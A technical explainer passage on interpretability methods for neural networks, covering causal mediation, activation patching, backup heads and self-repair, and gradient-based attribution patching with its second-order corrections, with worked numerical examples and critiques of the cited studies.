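For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the true statement and 8 on the false one. Mean ablation with the value 9 has a dose of 0 for both. Zero ablation has a dose of −9 for the true statement, because it pushes the activation far past the false statement's value of 8. For the false statement the dose is +9, so zero ablation strengthens the signal ninefold instead of removing it. Mean ablation can also have a large dose for an individual pair if the two activations are nearly equal, because the formula divides by their difference.

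### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) separated the direct and indirect effects of changing a language model's prompt. The indirect effect passes through a mediator, which is a neuron or an attention head. Reddy and colleagues later used mediation analysis to separate direct from indirect effects for input features.

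Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For any component, they then measured two further effects:

- direct effect: change "nurse" to "man", but hold the component at its value for "nurse"
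- indirect effect: keep "nurse", but give the component its value for "man"

The indirect effect is therefore an activation patching score. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried much of the bias, and that some components amplified each other's effects. They were surprised that the direct and indirect effects added up to approximately the total effect, since the network is nonlinear.

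Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to find where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, patches clean activations into a corrupted run. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle", they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually lost the answer. They then repeated the noisy run with one hidden state (the activation vector at one token and one layer) restored to its clean value:

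total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, noisy)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noisy with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noisy)

Across 1000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name.

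The scores of successive layers overlap because each layer's state is computed from the previous one, so the state at layer 16, for example, contains much of the same information as the state at layer 15. To separate the layers' roles, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at their noisy values while restoring a state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. The information in the lowest layers must therefore have reached the answer through later MLP layers.

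"Direct" has another meaning in research on transformers. Each attention head and MLP layer adds a vector to a running sum, the residual stream, from which the final layer computes the logits. A head's direct contribution is what its own vector adds to the logit difference, leaving out its influence on later components:

aᵢ = oᵢ · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

where oᵢ is the head's output, u_Mary and u_John are the vectors that turn the residual stream into the two logits, and s is the scale of the final normalization. In this sense the direct path starts at the head. In mediation analysis the direct effect is the part that bypasses it.

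### Redundant components

The earlier example of redundant features also applies to two neurons, a and b, where each has an activation of 1 and the output is min(1, a + b). The table adds the scores that other methods give the two neurons.

| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output when only this neuron is set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in output when only this neuron is restored, starting from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
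| Integrated Gradients (IG) from (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average causal effect (ACE), both independent and uniform on [0, 1] | 1/6 | 1/6 |

IG gives 1/2 because the derivative is 1 until both neurons reach 1/2 and 0 afterwards. The ACE is 1/6 because the mean output is 1 when a is set to 1 and 5/6 when a varies over its whole range.

Restoring one neuron from (0, 0) reveals its role here because the other neuron is still 0 and can't mask the effect. By contrast, min(a, b) needs both neurons, so restoring one has no effect, while removing one lowers the output from 1 to 0. It therefore makes sense to patch in both directions. IG avoids these zero effects but doesn't identify redundancy, since it also gives 1/2 to each neuron for (a + b)/2, where removing either one lowers the output.

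A backup component can have no effect on the output until another component fails. For example, let the output be a + (1 − a)b, add a neuron c that the output ignores, and set all three to 1. Then b and c have the same activation (1), derivative (0) and ablation effect (0). But if a is set to 0, ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating c still does nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based only on a component's activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact network can always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. The proof doesn't cover IG, which also uses gradients away from the actual activations and gives b a score of 1/2.

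Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a known set of primary components. They rank candidates by how much the size of the effect grows. The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed components, so they don't need to test every subset, and the number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

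They tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified three "name mover" heads that write the correct name to the output and eight backup heads. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' individual effects.

The new ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation, 58% for an IG-based method, and 67% for the best gradient-based score on the intact network. A gradient-based version of the two-step comparison also reached 94%, so most of the failure came from examining only the intact network rather than from using derivatives. The ranking depends on knowing the right primary heads. Its success rate fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues removed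 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies vision-language models when an image conflicts with what the model learned in training, and ablates the heads that promote the learned answer. In Qwen-VL 7B, no single-head ablation changed the prediction in 85.5% of the examples where ablating the whole group did. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single ablations still lowered the learned answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so this is not always the kind of redundancy in min(1, a + b). Many heads can each contribute too little to change the prediction alone, and the logit difference would detect these contributions even though a count of changed predictions would miss them.

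Some circuits also seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit that represents whether something is alive, then using the same discovery method to look for a backup in what remained. The method found no strong small circuit, although it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### How language models compensate for ablation

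McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported that when a layer of Chinchilla 7B was ablated, other layers compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of such self-repair to normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, normalization scales up the remaining contributions. They attributed another part to neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less once the head is ablated. They found self-repair noisy and doubted that it had a single mechanism.

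Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the separate parts on the IOI task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the drop in the logit difference as follows:

drop = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. R is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict and have less to suppress after the ablation. B is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the network made up for 0.97 logits. The other components (B) contributed 0.51, reduced suppression (R) 0.32 and normalization (N) 0.14.

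Gupta and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different sizes, ablating enough heads in each to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They repeated the ablation while holding the responding heads at their clean values, so those heads could not compensate. The table gives the results in logits for three of the six models.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop with backup heads held | Drop with backup and suppression heads held |
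|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablating the heads slightly increased the logit difference, so judging by an ablation score, they would seem to do nothing useful. In the largest model, heads with a similar direct contribution get a score of 0.58. This gap is partly due to copy suppression, which lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. Ablation scores are therefore hard to compare across model sizes.

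The larger models still have useful backups. In the 12B model, the other heads restored only 0.07 logits in total, but stopping the selected backup heads from responding increased the damage by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in different heads may partly cancel, but they have not tested this. Their results cover one kind of prompt and mostly zero ablation, which may push the activations outside their normal range.

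Components also oppose one another without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite). The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. A layer's direct contribution can therefore overstate how much of its output remains at the end of the network. This opposition can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern.

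Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is the release of opposition that already exists in the intact model. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on true-or-false judgments. They varied the dose λ at these neurons and measured the contribution of later units to the answer. A unit's contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

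A negative slope γ means the unit supports the answer more as the original signal gets weaker. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at other doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

A straight line rules out a unit that switches on suddenly at a threshold, but it doesn't rule out a backup. With own = 1 and γ = −1, a unit contributes 0 in the clean run (λ = 1) and 1 when the signal is gone (λ = 0), just as a dormant backup would. The units that Ahmad and colleagues highlight did oppose the answer in the clean run, which supports their account for those units. But they chose the 81 units by the true-or-false words that the units promote or suppress, and most of their evidence comes from one task, so the evidence doesn't establish a single explanation for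 all self-repair.

### Gradient norms and joint ablation

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares gradients with ablation in small transformers that reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had 16 attention heads and four MLP layers. Ye trained them on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye scored each component by the size of its gradient, and separately by the drop in accuracy when its output was replaced with the mean. The rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Across ten sorting networks trained from different random starts, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

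The gradient in this comparison is the derivative of the loss with respect to the component's weights, not its activation. Suppose a component's output is o = Wz, where W is a weight matrix and z the vector it multiplies. For a single token, the size of the weight gradient is

|∂L/∂o| · |z|

while the first-order estimate of how the loss changes when o is set to zero is

−(∂L/∂o) · o

The weight gradient has no sign, and it can be large even if o points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. Ye acknowledges that it measures sensitivity to changes in the parameters. People use it to decide which components to prune, so the comparison is relevant to pruning, but it is much weaker evidence about attribution methods that use activation gradients. Ye compared gradient rankings with activation patching only in a preliminary check on one network, where the correlation was −0.445.

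Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting networks, ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them jointly lowered it by 43.8. Ye reports this as 14 times more damage than the individual results predict, but that figure compares the effect of a whole group with the average effect of one member, so it would exceed 1 even if the effects simply added up. Ye doesn't state how many components the joint ablations removed, but his counts imply about 3.5 such heads per network. If he removed all of them, adding the individual effects would predict a drop of about 11 points, and the measured drop was about four times as large.

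That is still a large interaction, and Ye attributes it to redundancy. The metric may also contribute, because an answer counts as correct only if every number in the list is right. Several losses that are each too small to change most answers could together make most of them wrong. Jointly ablating randomly chosen heads would show how much of the collapse is specific to this group.

The result also partly supports the gradient ranking. The high-gradient heads matter a great deal as a group, which single ablation does not detect. When Ye removed the two most extreme components of each type from the sorting networks, accuracy fell by 25.4 points for the high-gradient type and 13.9 points for the type that gradients undervalued. In the reversal networks, the drops were 10.1 and 36.4 points respectively. Redundancy doesn't always raise gradients, as min(1, a + b) shows.

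### Activations the network never produces

Patching uses activations from real runs, but it can combine them in ways that never occur naturally. The risk is greater when researchers patch only one direction in a component's activation space, a technique called subspace patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that this can make the direction appear to carry the information the model uses when it does not.

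For example, let a hidden layer have two neurons, p and q. Neuron p is −1 for one prompt and 1 for another, but no later layer uses it. Neuron q determines the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. Now patch only the diagonal direction, along which p and q rise together:

1. On the first prompt, the activations are (−1, 0). On the second, they are (1, 0).
2. The component along the diagonal is (−1/2, −1/2) for the first prompt and (1/2, 1/2) for the second.
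3. Replacing it in the first run adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 1).

Patching along the diagonal direction changes the output from 0 to 1, but only because it sets q to a value that q never has in normal use. The change makes the direction seem to carry the difference between the prompts to the output, even though patching p alone, q alone or both together leaves the output at 0.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute how serious this is. They replied that the definition of an illusion also covers some reasonable explanations, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. A simple precaution is to patch the whole component as well. If patching a single direction has a much larger effect than patching the complete activation, as in the example, the intervention may have activated a normally inactive pathway.

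### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues also tested their conclusion by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value vector when multiplied by a key vector. The key k represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, and a new value v makes the model give a different answer, such as Paris. ROME changes W so that Wk = v while changing the other stored associations as little as possible. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time on a standard test.

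Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so a high score alone is little evidence that the facts were in the layer that Meng and colleagues edited. They relied more on whether an edit carried over to rephrased prompts and left other facts unchanged. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME edits often fail to carry over to synonyms or to the same relation stated in reverse. It concludes that the edits change patterns of words more than knowledge.

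Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing did not help in choosing which MLP layer to edit to replace a fact. In one variant of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

Causal tracing can measure effects correctly even when edits to other layers succeed. Suppose an early layer writes "Seattle" to the residual stream and a later layer normally adds nothing. Tracing correctly identifies the early layer, but an editor can make the later layer subtract "Seattle" and add "Paris", which works as well as editing the early layer. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. If so, a successful edit to one of them can't show where the fact was stored before.

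Later work suggests that localization can still help when it identifies a mechanism. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues distinguished components that look up a fact from components selected mainly because they preserve the output. Edits to the lookup components were more robust when the question's form changed, and the model was less likely to relearn the original fact.

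## Gradient estimates of activation patching

Activation patching requires a forward pass for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1024-token prompt, because each neuron has a separate activation at every token. Averaging the effects over many prompts multiplies the number of passes.

Attribution patching, from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching every component. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total, rather than a separate pass for each component.

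### The estimate and its cost

Let a be a component's activation in the run that receives the patch, let a + d be its activation in the other run, and let M be the metric, such as the logit difference. Activation patching measures M(a + d) − M(a). Attribution patching uses the first-order Taylor expansion around a:

M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · d

The estimate is the gradient times the change in activation. Shrikumar and colleagues used the same product for neurons, with a black image as the reference. For a language model, the steps are:

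1. Run both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run one backward pass from the metric through the run that receives the patch. This gives the gradient with respect to every activation at once.
3. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two stored activations and add up the products.

The last step needs no further passes through the network. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole method takes about as much as four forward passes, however many components there are. Nanda compares this with patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL. The model has 48 layers of 25 heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens requires 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch each head at all positions together, then patch positions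 separately only for the heads that matter.

The estimates are also additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. Measured effects are not generally additive. In the earlier example with the output min(1, a + b), attribution patching correctly estimates 0 for removing either neuron alone, but it also estimates 0 for removing both, even though that lowers the output by 1.

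Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidates, which a researcher then checks with activation patching, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification. Underestimating a component's score is the more serious error in this workflow because the component may never be checked, whereas an overestimate wastes one forward pass.

### A sigmoid patched from 4 to −4

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from near 0 to near 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the metric is σ(z) and a patch changes z from 4 to −4, so d = −8.

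| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | σ(−4) − σ(4) = 0.018 − 0.982 | −0.964 |
| First-order estimate | σ′(4) · (−8) = 0.01766 · (−8) | −0.141 |
| Second-order term | ½ · σ″(4) · (−8)² = 32 · (−0.01703) | −0.545 |
| Second-order estimate | −0.141 − 0.545 | −0.686 |

Attribution patching recovers only 15% of the effect, because it extends the slope at z = 4 across a region where the function is much steeper. In the other direction, from −4 to 4, it estimates 0.141 instead of 0.964, because the function is equally flat at −4. Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. This example is an exception, because activation patching measures the effect exactly.

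The estimate can also be too large. From 0 to 4, the sigmoid rises by 0.482, but its slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 4 · 0.25 = 1. The second derivative at 0 is zero, so adding the second-order term doesn't change the estimate.

The linear estimate is accurate for a small patch. Patching from 4 to 3.9 has a true effect of −0.00185, and the estimate is −0.00177. This fits Nanda's experience that the approximation is decent for "small" activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for an entire residual stream.

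Some metrics make the estimate useless for every patch. The KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the clean one, is 0 in the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is 0. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore uses task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. A second-order term would not vanish in the same way, because the divergence curves upward from its minimum.

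### How well the estimates agree with measured effects

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges. An edge is the connection through which one component reads what an earlier component wrote to the residual stream. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of corrupting each edge, averages the estimate's absolute value over prompt pairs, and keeps the k edges with the highest averages as the circuit.

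"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), completing a docstring (the description of a Python function), and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a year with a later one. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit for each task, which served as the correct answer. EAP was best at separating circuit edges from other edges on two tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence as its metric.

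But the estimates were not accurate. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues also measured the edges' exact effects, and the R² between measured and estimated effects was only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. They interpret this as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look twice as important as they are, but that doesn't follow, because the weak correlation alone is enough to produce a slope near one half. When two sets of scores have the same spread, the slope of an ordinary regression line between them equals their correlation, which here is the square root of 0.27, or 0.52.

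Some of the outliers were real overestimates. Syed and colleagues moved an edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and found that the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, much as the sigmoid does between 0 and 4.

Estimates can correlate weakly with true effects and still recover a circuit well, because recovery only requires ranking the circuit's edges above the others. Suppose three circuit edges have true effects of 3, 2 and 2, two other edges have no effect, and the estimates, in the same order, are 2, 9, 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The R² is only 0.23, largely because of the estimate of 9, but the three circuit edges still have the highest estimates.

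The benchmark also tested agreement with circuits found by hand, not which method came closer to the measured effects. An edge can belong to such a circuit even if corrupting it alone does little, for instance because another edge compensates. ACDC also tests each edge in a network it has already partly pruned, so an early mistake can affect later decisions. EAP's success is therefore no evidence that a gradient measures an effect better than an intervention does. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, so the exact interventions still added information.

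Agreement between gradient estimates and patching can differ sharply between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming absent objects, or deleting it. They then patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates the robot's movements, and compared the effects of patching on the model's loss with the gradient estimates.

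| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates at four layers were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative, from about −0.05 to −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation as the cause. That can't fully explain the poor agreement, because the Pearson correlation stays below 0.1 even without the reversed-direction instructions. The models differ in architecture, but also in too many other ways for the comparison to identify a cause. The comparison does show that checking the estimates in one model is no reason to trust them in another.

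### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of underestimates and proposed a repair for each. They call the combined method AtP*.

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares each position's query vector with the key vectors of the positions it can read, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of that key's score, so the example above can describe a real head. The patch lowers the attention weight from 0.98 to 0.02, but the gradient estimate captures little of that drop.

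The repair recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a patched query, the estimate is

Σₖ (patched weightₖ − clean weightₖ) · ∂M/∂weightₖ

where k runs over the positions the head can read. In the sigmoid example, the change in weight is now the correct −0.964, and the estimate is exact if the metric depends linearly on the weight. A key can affect the attention weights of many queries, so its estimate adds up the changes for all of them. The repair takes less computation than two forward passes for all queries and keys together. In Pythia-12B, many of the underestimated components on one prompt pair were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights strongly, and this repair accounted for most of the improvement.

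The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, which is 90% too low.

Kramár and colleagues break up the cancellation with GradDrop, which removes one layer at a time from the backward pass. With L layers, it sets the gradient through each layer to 0 in turn, computes an estimate for every component, and combines the absolute values:

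score = [1/(L − 1)] · Σ |estimate without layer l|, summed over all layers l

For example, suppose the network has six layers, the head is in layer 1 and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 2. Removing layer 2 leaves the direct effect of 5. Removing the head's own layer gives 0, and removing any of the other four layers leaves the estimate at 0.05. The score is (5 + 0 + 4 × 0.05)/5 = 1.04, so the head no longer looks unimportant. But the score is twice the true effect and has no sign, so GradDrop is better suited to choosing which components to verify than to measuring their effects. GradDrop takes L extra backward passes.

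To check that cancellation was responsible, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the underestimated components that GradDrop corrected most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The two large ratios are consistent with cancellation. The third component has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" compares ways to speed up activation patching. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives, and AtP* improved on it further. The paper also gives a test for missed effects. After verifying the highest-ranked components, a researcher patches random groups of the remaining ones and uses the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

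### Gradients along a path

Another way to handle saturation is to average the gradient over S steps between the clean and corrupted activations. Hanna and colleagues (2024) do this in EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution with Integrated Gradients.

The average gradient depends on which activations move. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares EAP-IG, which moves all activations together, with a version that moves one component and leaves the others at their clean values. The one-component estimate converges to that component's activation patching effect as the number of steps grows. For the sigmoid, ten steps give −0.962, and the true effect is −0.964.

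Moving all activations together takes only S forward and S backward passes for the whole network, but it measures a different quantity. The table compares the two paths on two neurons that both go from 1 to 0, and each entry is one neuron's score.

| Output | Effect of patching one neuron | Gradient estimate | One neuron moves | Both neurons move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
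| ab | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |

The joint path detects a contribution from the redundant neurons that patching one neuron misses, which is useful when the aim is to find a complete circuit. It makes the estimate worse for the product, where the plain gradient is already exact. EAP-IG is therefore not always more accurate than attribution patching. Méloux and colleagues documented that its scores also vary with the prompts and settings.

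EAP-GP (2025) also aims to reduce the effect of saturation on automated circuit discovery. Zhang and Wang group it with RelP, which changes the rules of backpropagation, and credit both with finding more faithful circuits.

### Curvature and the reliability of an estimate

Zhang and Wang start from the next term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M · d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation, so it includes everything the later layers do in response to the patch. The remainder is at most L₃|d|³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how fast H changes along the patch. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from three points on each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

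They conclude that most of the error comes from the response of the downstream network, not from the curvature of the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the metric with f″(z), the second derivative of the neuron's activation function at its input z. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two correlated at only 0.04. Using ½f″(z)d² as a correction led to errors above 750%, worse than using no correction.

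However, this comparison doesn't separate local from downstream curvature. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = (∂M/∂f) · f″(z) + (∂²M/∂f²) · f′(z)²

The neuron's own curvature contributes f″(z) multiplied by ∂M/∂f, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric. Zhang and Wang's local correction leaves out ∂M/∂f, so it could fail even if the later layers were linear.

Their own results suggest that the activation function matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when patching a neuron's value before the activation function and 4.3% when patching it afterwards, even though the same layers follow in both cases. For an attention head's output, all the curvature is downstream by definition. The diagnosis is therefore sound for head outputs but doubtful for neurons before activation.

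To flag unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate:

R = |dᵀHd| / (2 |∇M · d|)

The omitted term is small when R is far below 1, and the error may be as large as the estimate when R is near 1. For the sigmoid from 4 to −4, R is 0.545/0.141 = 3.9, which correctly indicates a large error; the actual error is 5.8 times the estimate. From 0 to 4, R is 0 because the second derivative is 0 at the starting point, although the estimate is more than twice the true effect. A low R is therefore reliable only when the patch is small enough for the second-order expansion to be accurate.

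Among 3600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. When one component with such an error and one without were picked at random, the one with the large error had the higher score 70% of the time. Zhang and Wang report that this figure rises above 97% in every model they tested when they exclude the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

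### The Hessian-vector correction

The correction adds the missing term:

corrected estimate = ∇M · d + ½ dᵀHd

H can be enormous, since a component with n activation values has n² second derivatives. The calculation avoids building it:

1. Compute the gradient ∇M and keep the record of how it depends on the activation.
2. Multiply the gradient by d, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is the Hessian-vector product Hd.
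4. Multiply by d again, take half and add it to the first-order estimate.

This takes two backward passes. On Pythia-410M, the time per prompt rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

Zhang and Wang propose a three-stage workflow: score all components with attribution patching, flag those with a high R, and correct only the flagged ones. With a threshold of 0.1 on the IOI task in GPT-2, they report 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. But R already contains dᵀHd, so computing R for every component also gives the correction for every component. The workflow therefore saves computation only if computing R isn't counted. R is more useful for choosing which components to correct in several steps or patch exactly.

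A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The multi-step form divides the patch into K equal parts and makes a second-order estimate for each:

Σₖ [ ∇M(aₖ) · d/K + ½ (d/K)ᵀ H(aₖ) (d/K) ], with aₖ = a + (k/K)d and k from 0 to K − 1

The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K². When the input to a sigmoid goes from 4 to −4, the output changes by −0.964. One corrected step estimates this change as −0.686, two steps as −1.207 and five as −0.979, so the estimates can overshoot before they settle. Five corrected steps take ten backward passes. Ten plain gradient steps take the same number and give a closer estimate, −0.962, partly because the sigmoid has the same slope at 4 and −4.

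### One product for all components

The main argument for the correction is that it takes little computation for a large model. The table gives the number of passes needed to score all 1024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B on one prompt pair, not counting the two runs that store the activations.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1024 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 1 |
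| EAP-IG, 10 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients for one head at a time, 10 steps | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Hessian-vector correction for one head at a time | 0 | 1025 |
| One Hessian-vector product for all heads | 0 | 2 |

Zhang and Wang say that a single Hessian-vector product, with d covering all components together, yields the correction for each component, but this product includes interactions between components. For example, when the output is ab and each neuron is patched from 1 to 0, the first-order estimate for a is −1. This is exact because the output is linear in a, so a's own second-order term is 0. The joint product also includes the change in b, which adds ½ and changes the estimate to −½, the same value that the joint path gives.

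Separate corrections avoid the problem, but then the method takes more computation than activation patching, which is exact. Zhang and Wang estimate that running Integrated Gradients on one head at a time would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of this size. Each of its ten steps needs a forward and a backward pass, so each head takes as much computation as about 30 forward passes. Exact patching needs only one forward pass per head, so at the same rate it would take about 20 GPU-hours. Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the single-step correction on the larger models. Exact patching is therefore a serious alternative for attention heads, but for neurons or edges it quickly requires too many separate passes.

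### What the correction achieves

For their main measure, Zhang and Wang average the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, then divide by the range of true effects. The table gives this error in percent for eight of their fourteen combinations of model and task. In the factual tasks, the model has to complete a statement of fact. A dash means they considered the method too slow to run.

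| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, one head at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
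| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

The five-step correction works very well on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the single correction more than doubles the error because the patches are too large for a second-order expansion. Five steps bring the error slightly below its original level. On the factual tasks, large errors remain with every method. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with an error below 40% on a factual task, at 32%.

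Adding steps to Integrated Gradients doesn't seem to remove the error. When applied to one head at a time, the method should converge to the measured effect as the number of steps grows, but on IOI in Pythia-410M its error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Curvature doesn't easily explain an error that stays this large. Either the metric changes too abruptly for this many steps to capture, or the estimates and the reference measurements differ in some other way. Until someone finds the cause, we can't tell from the factual results how much of the error in attribution patching is second-order.

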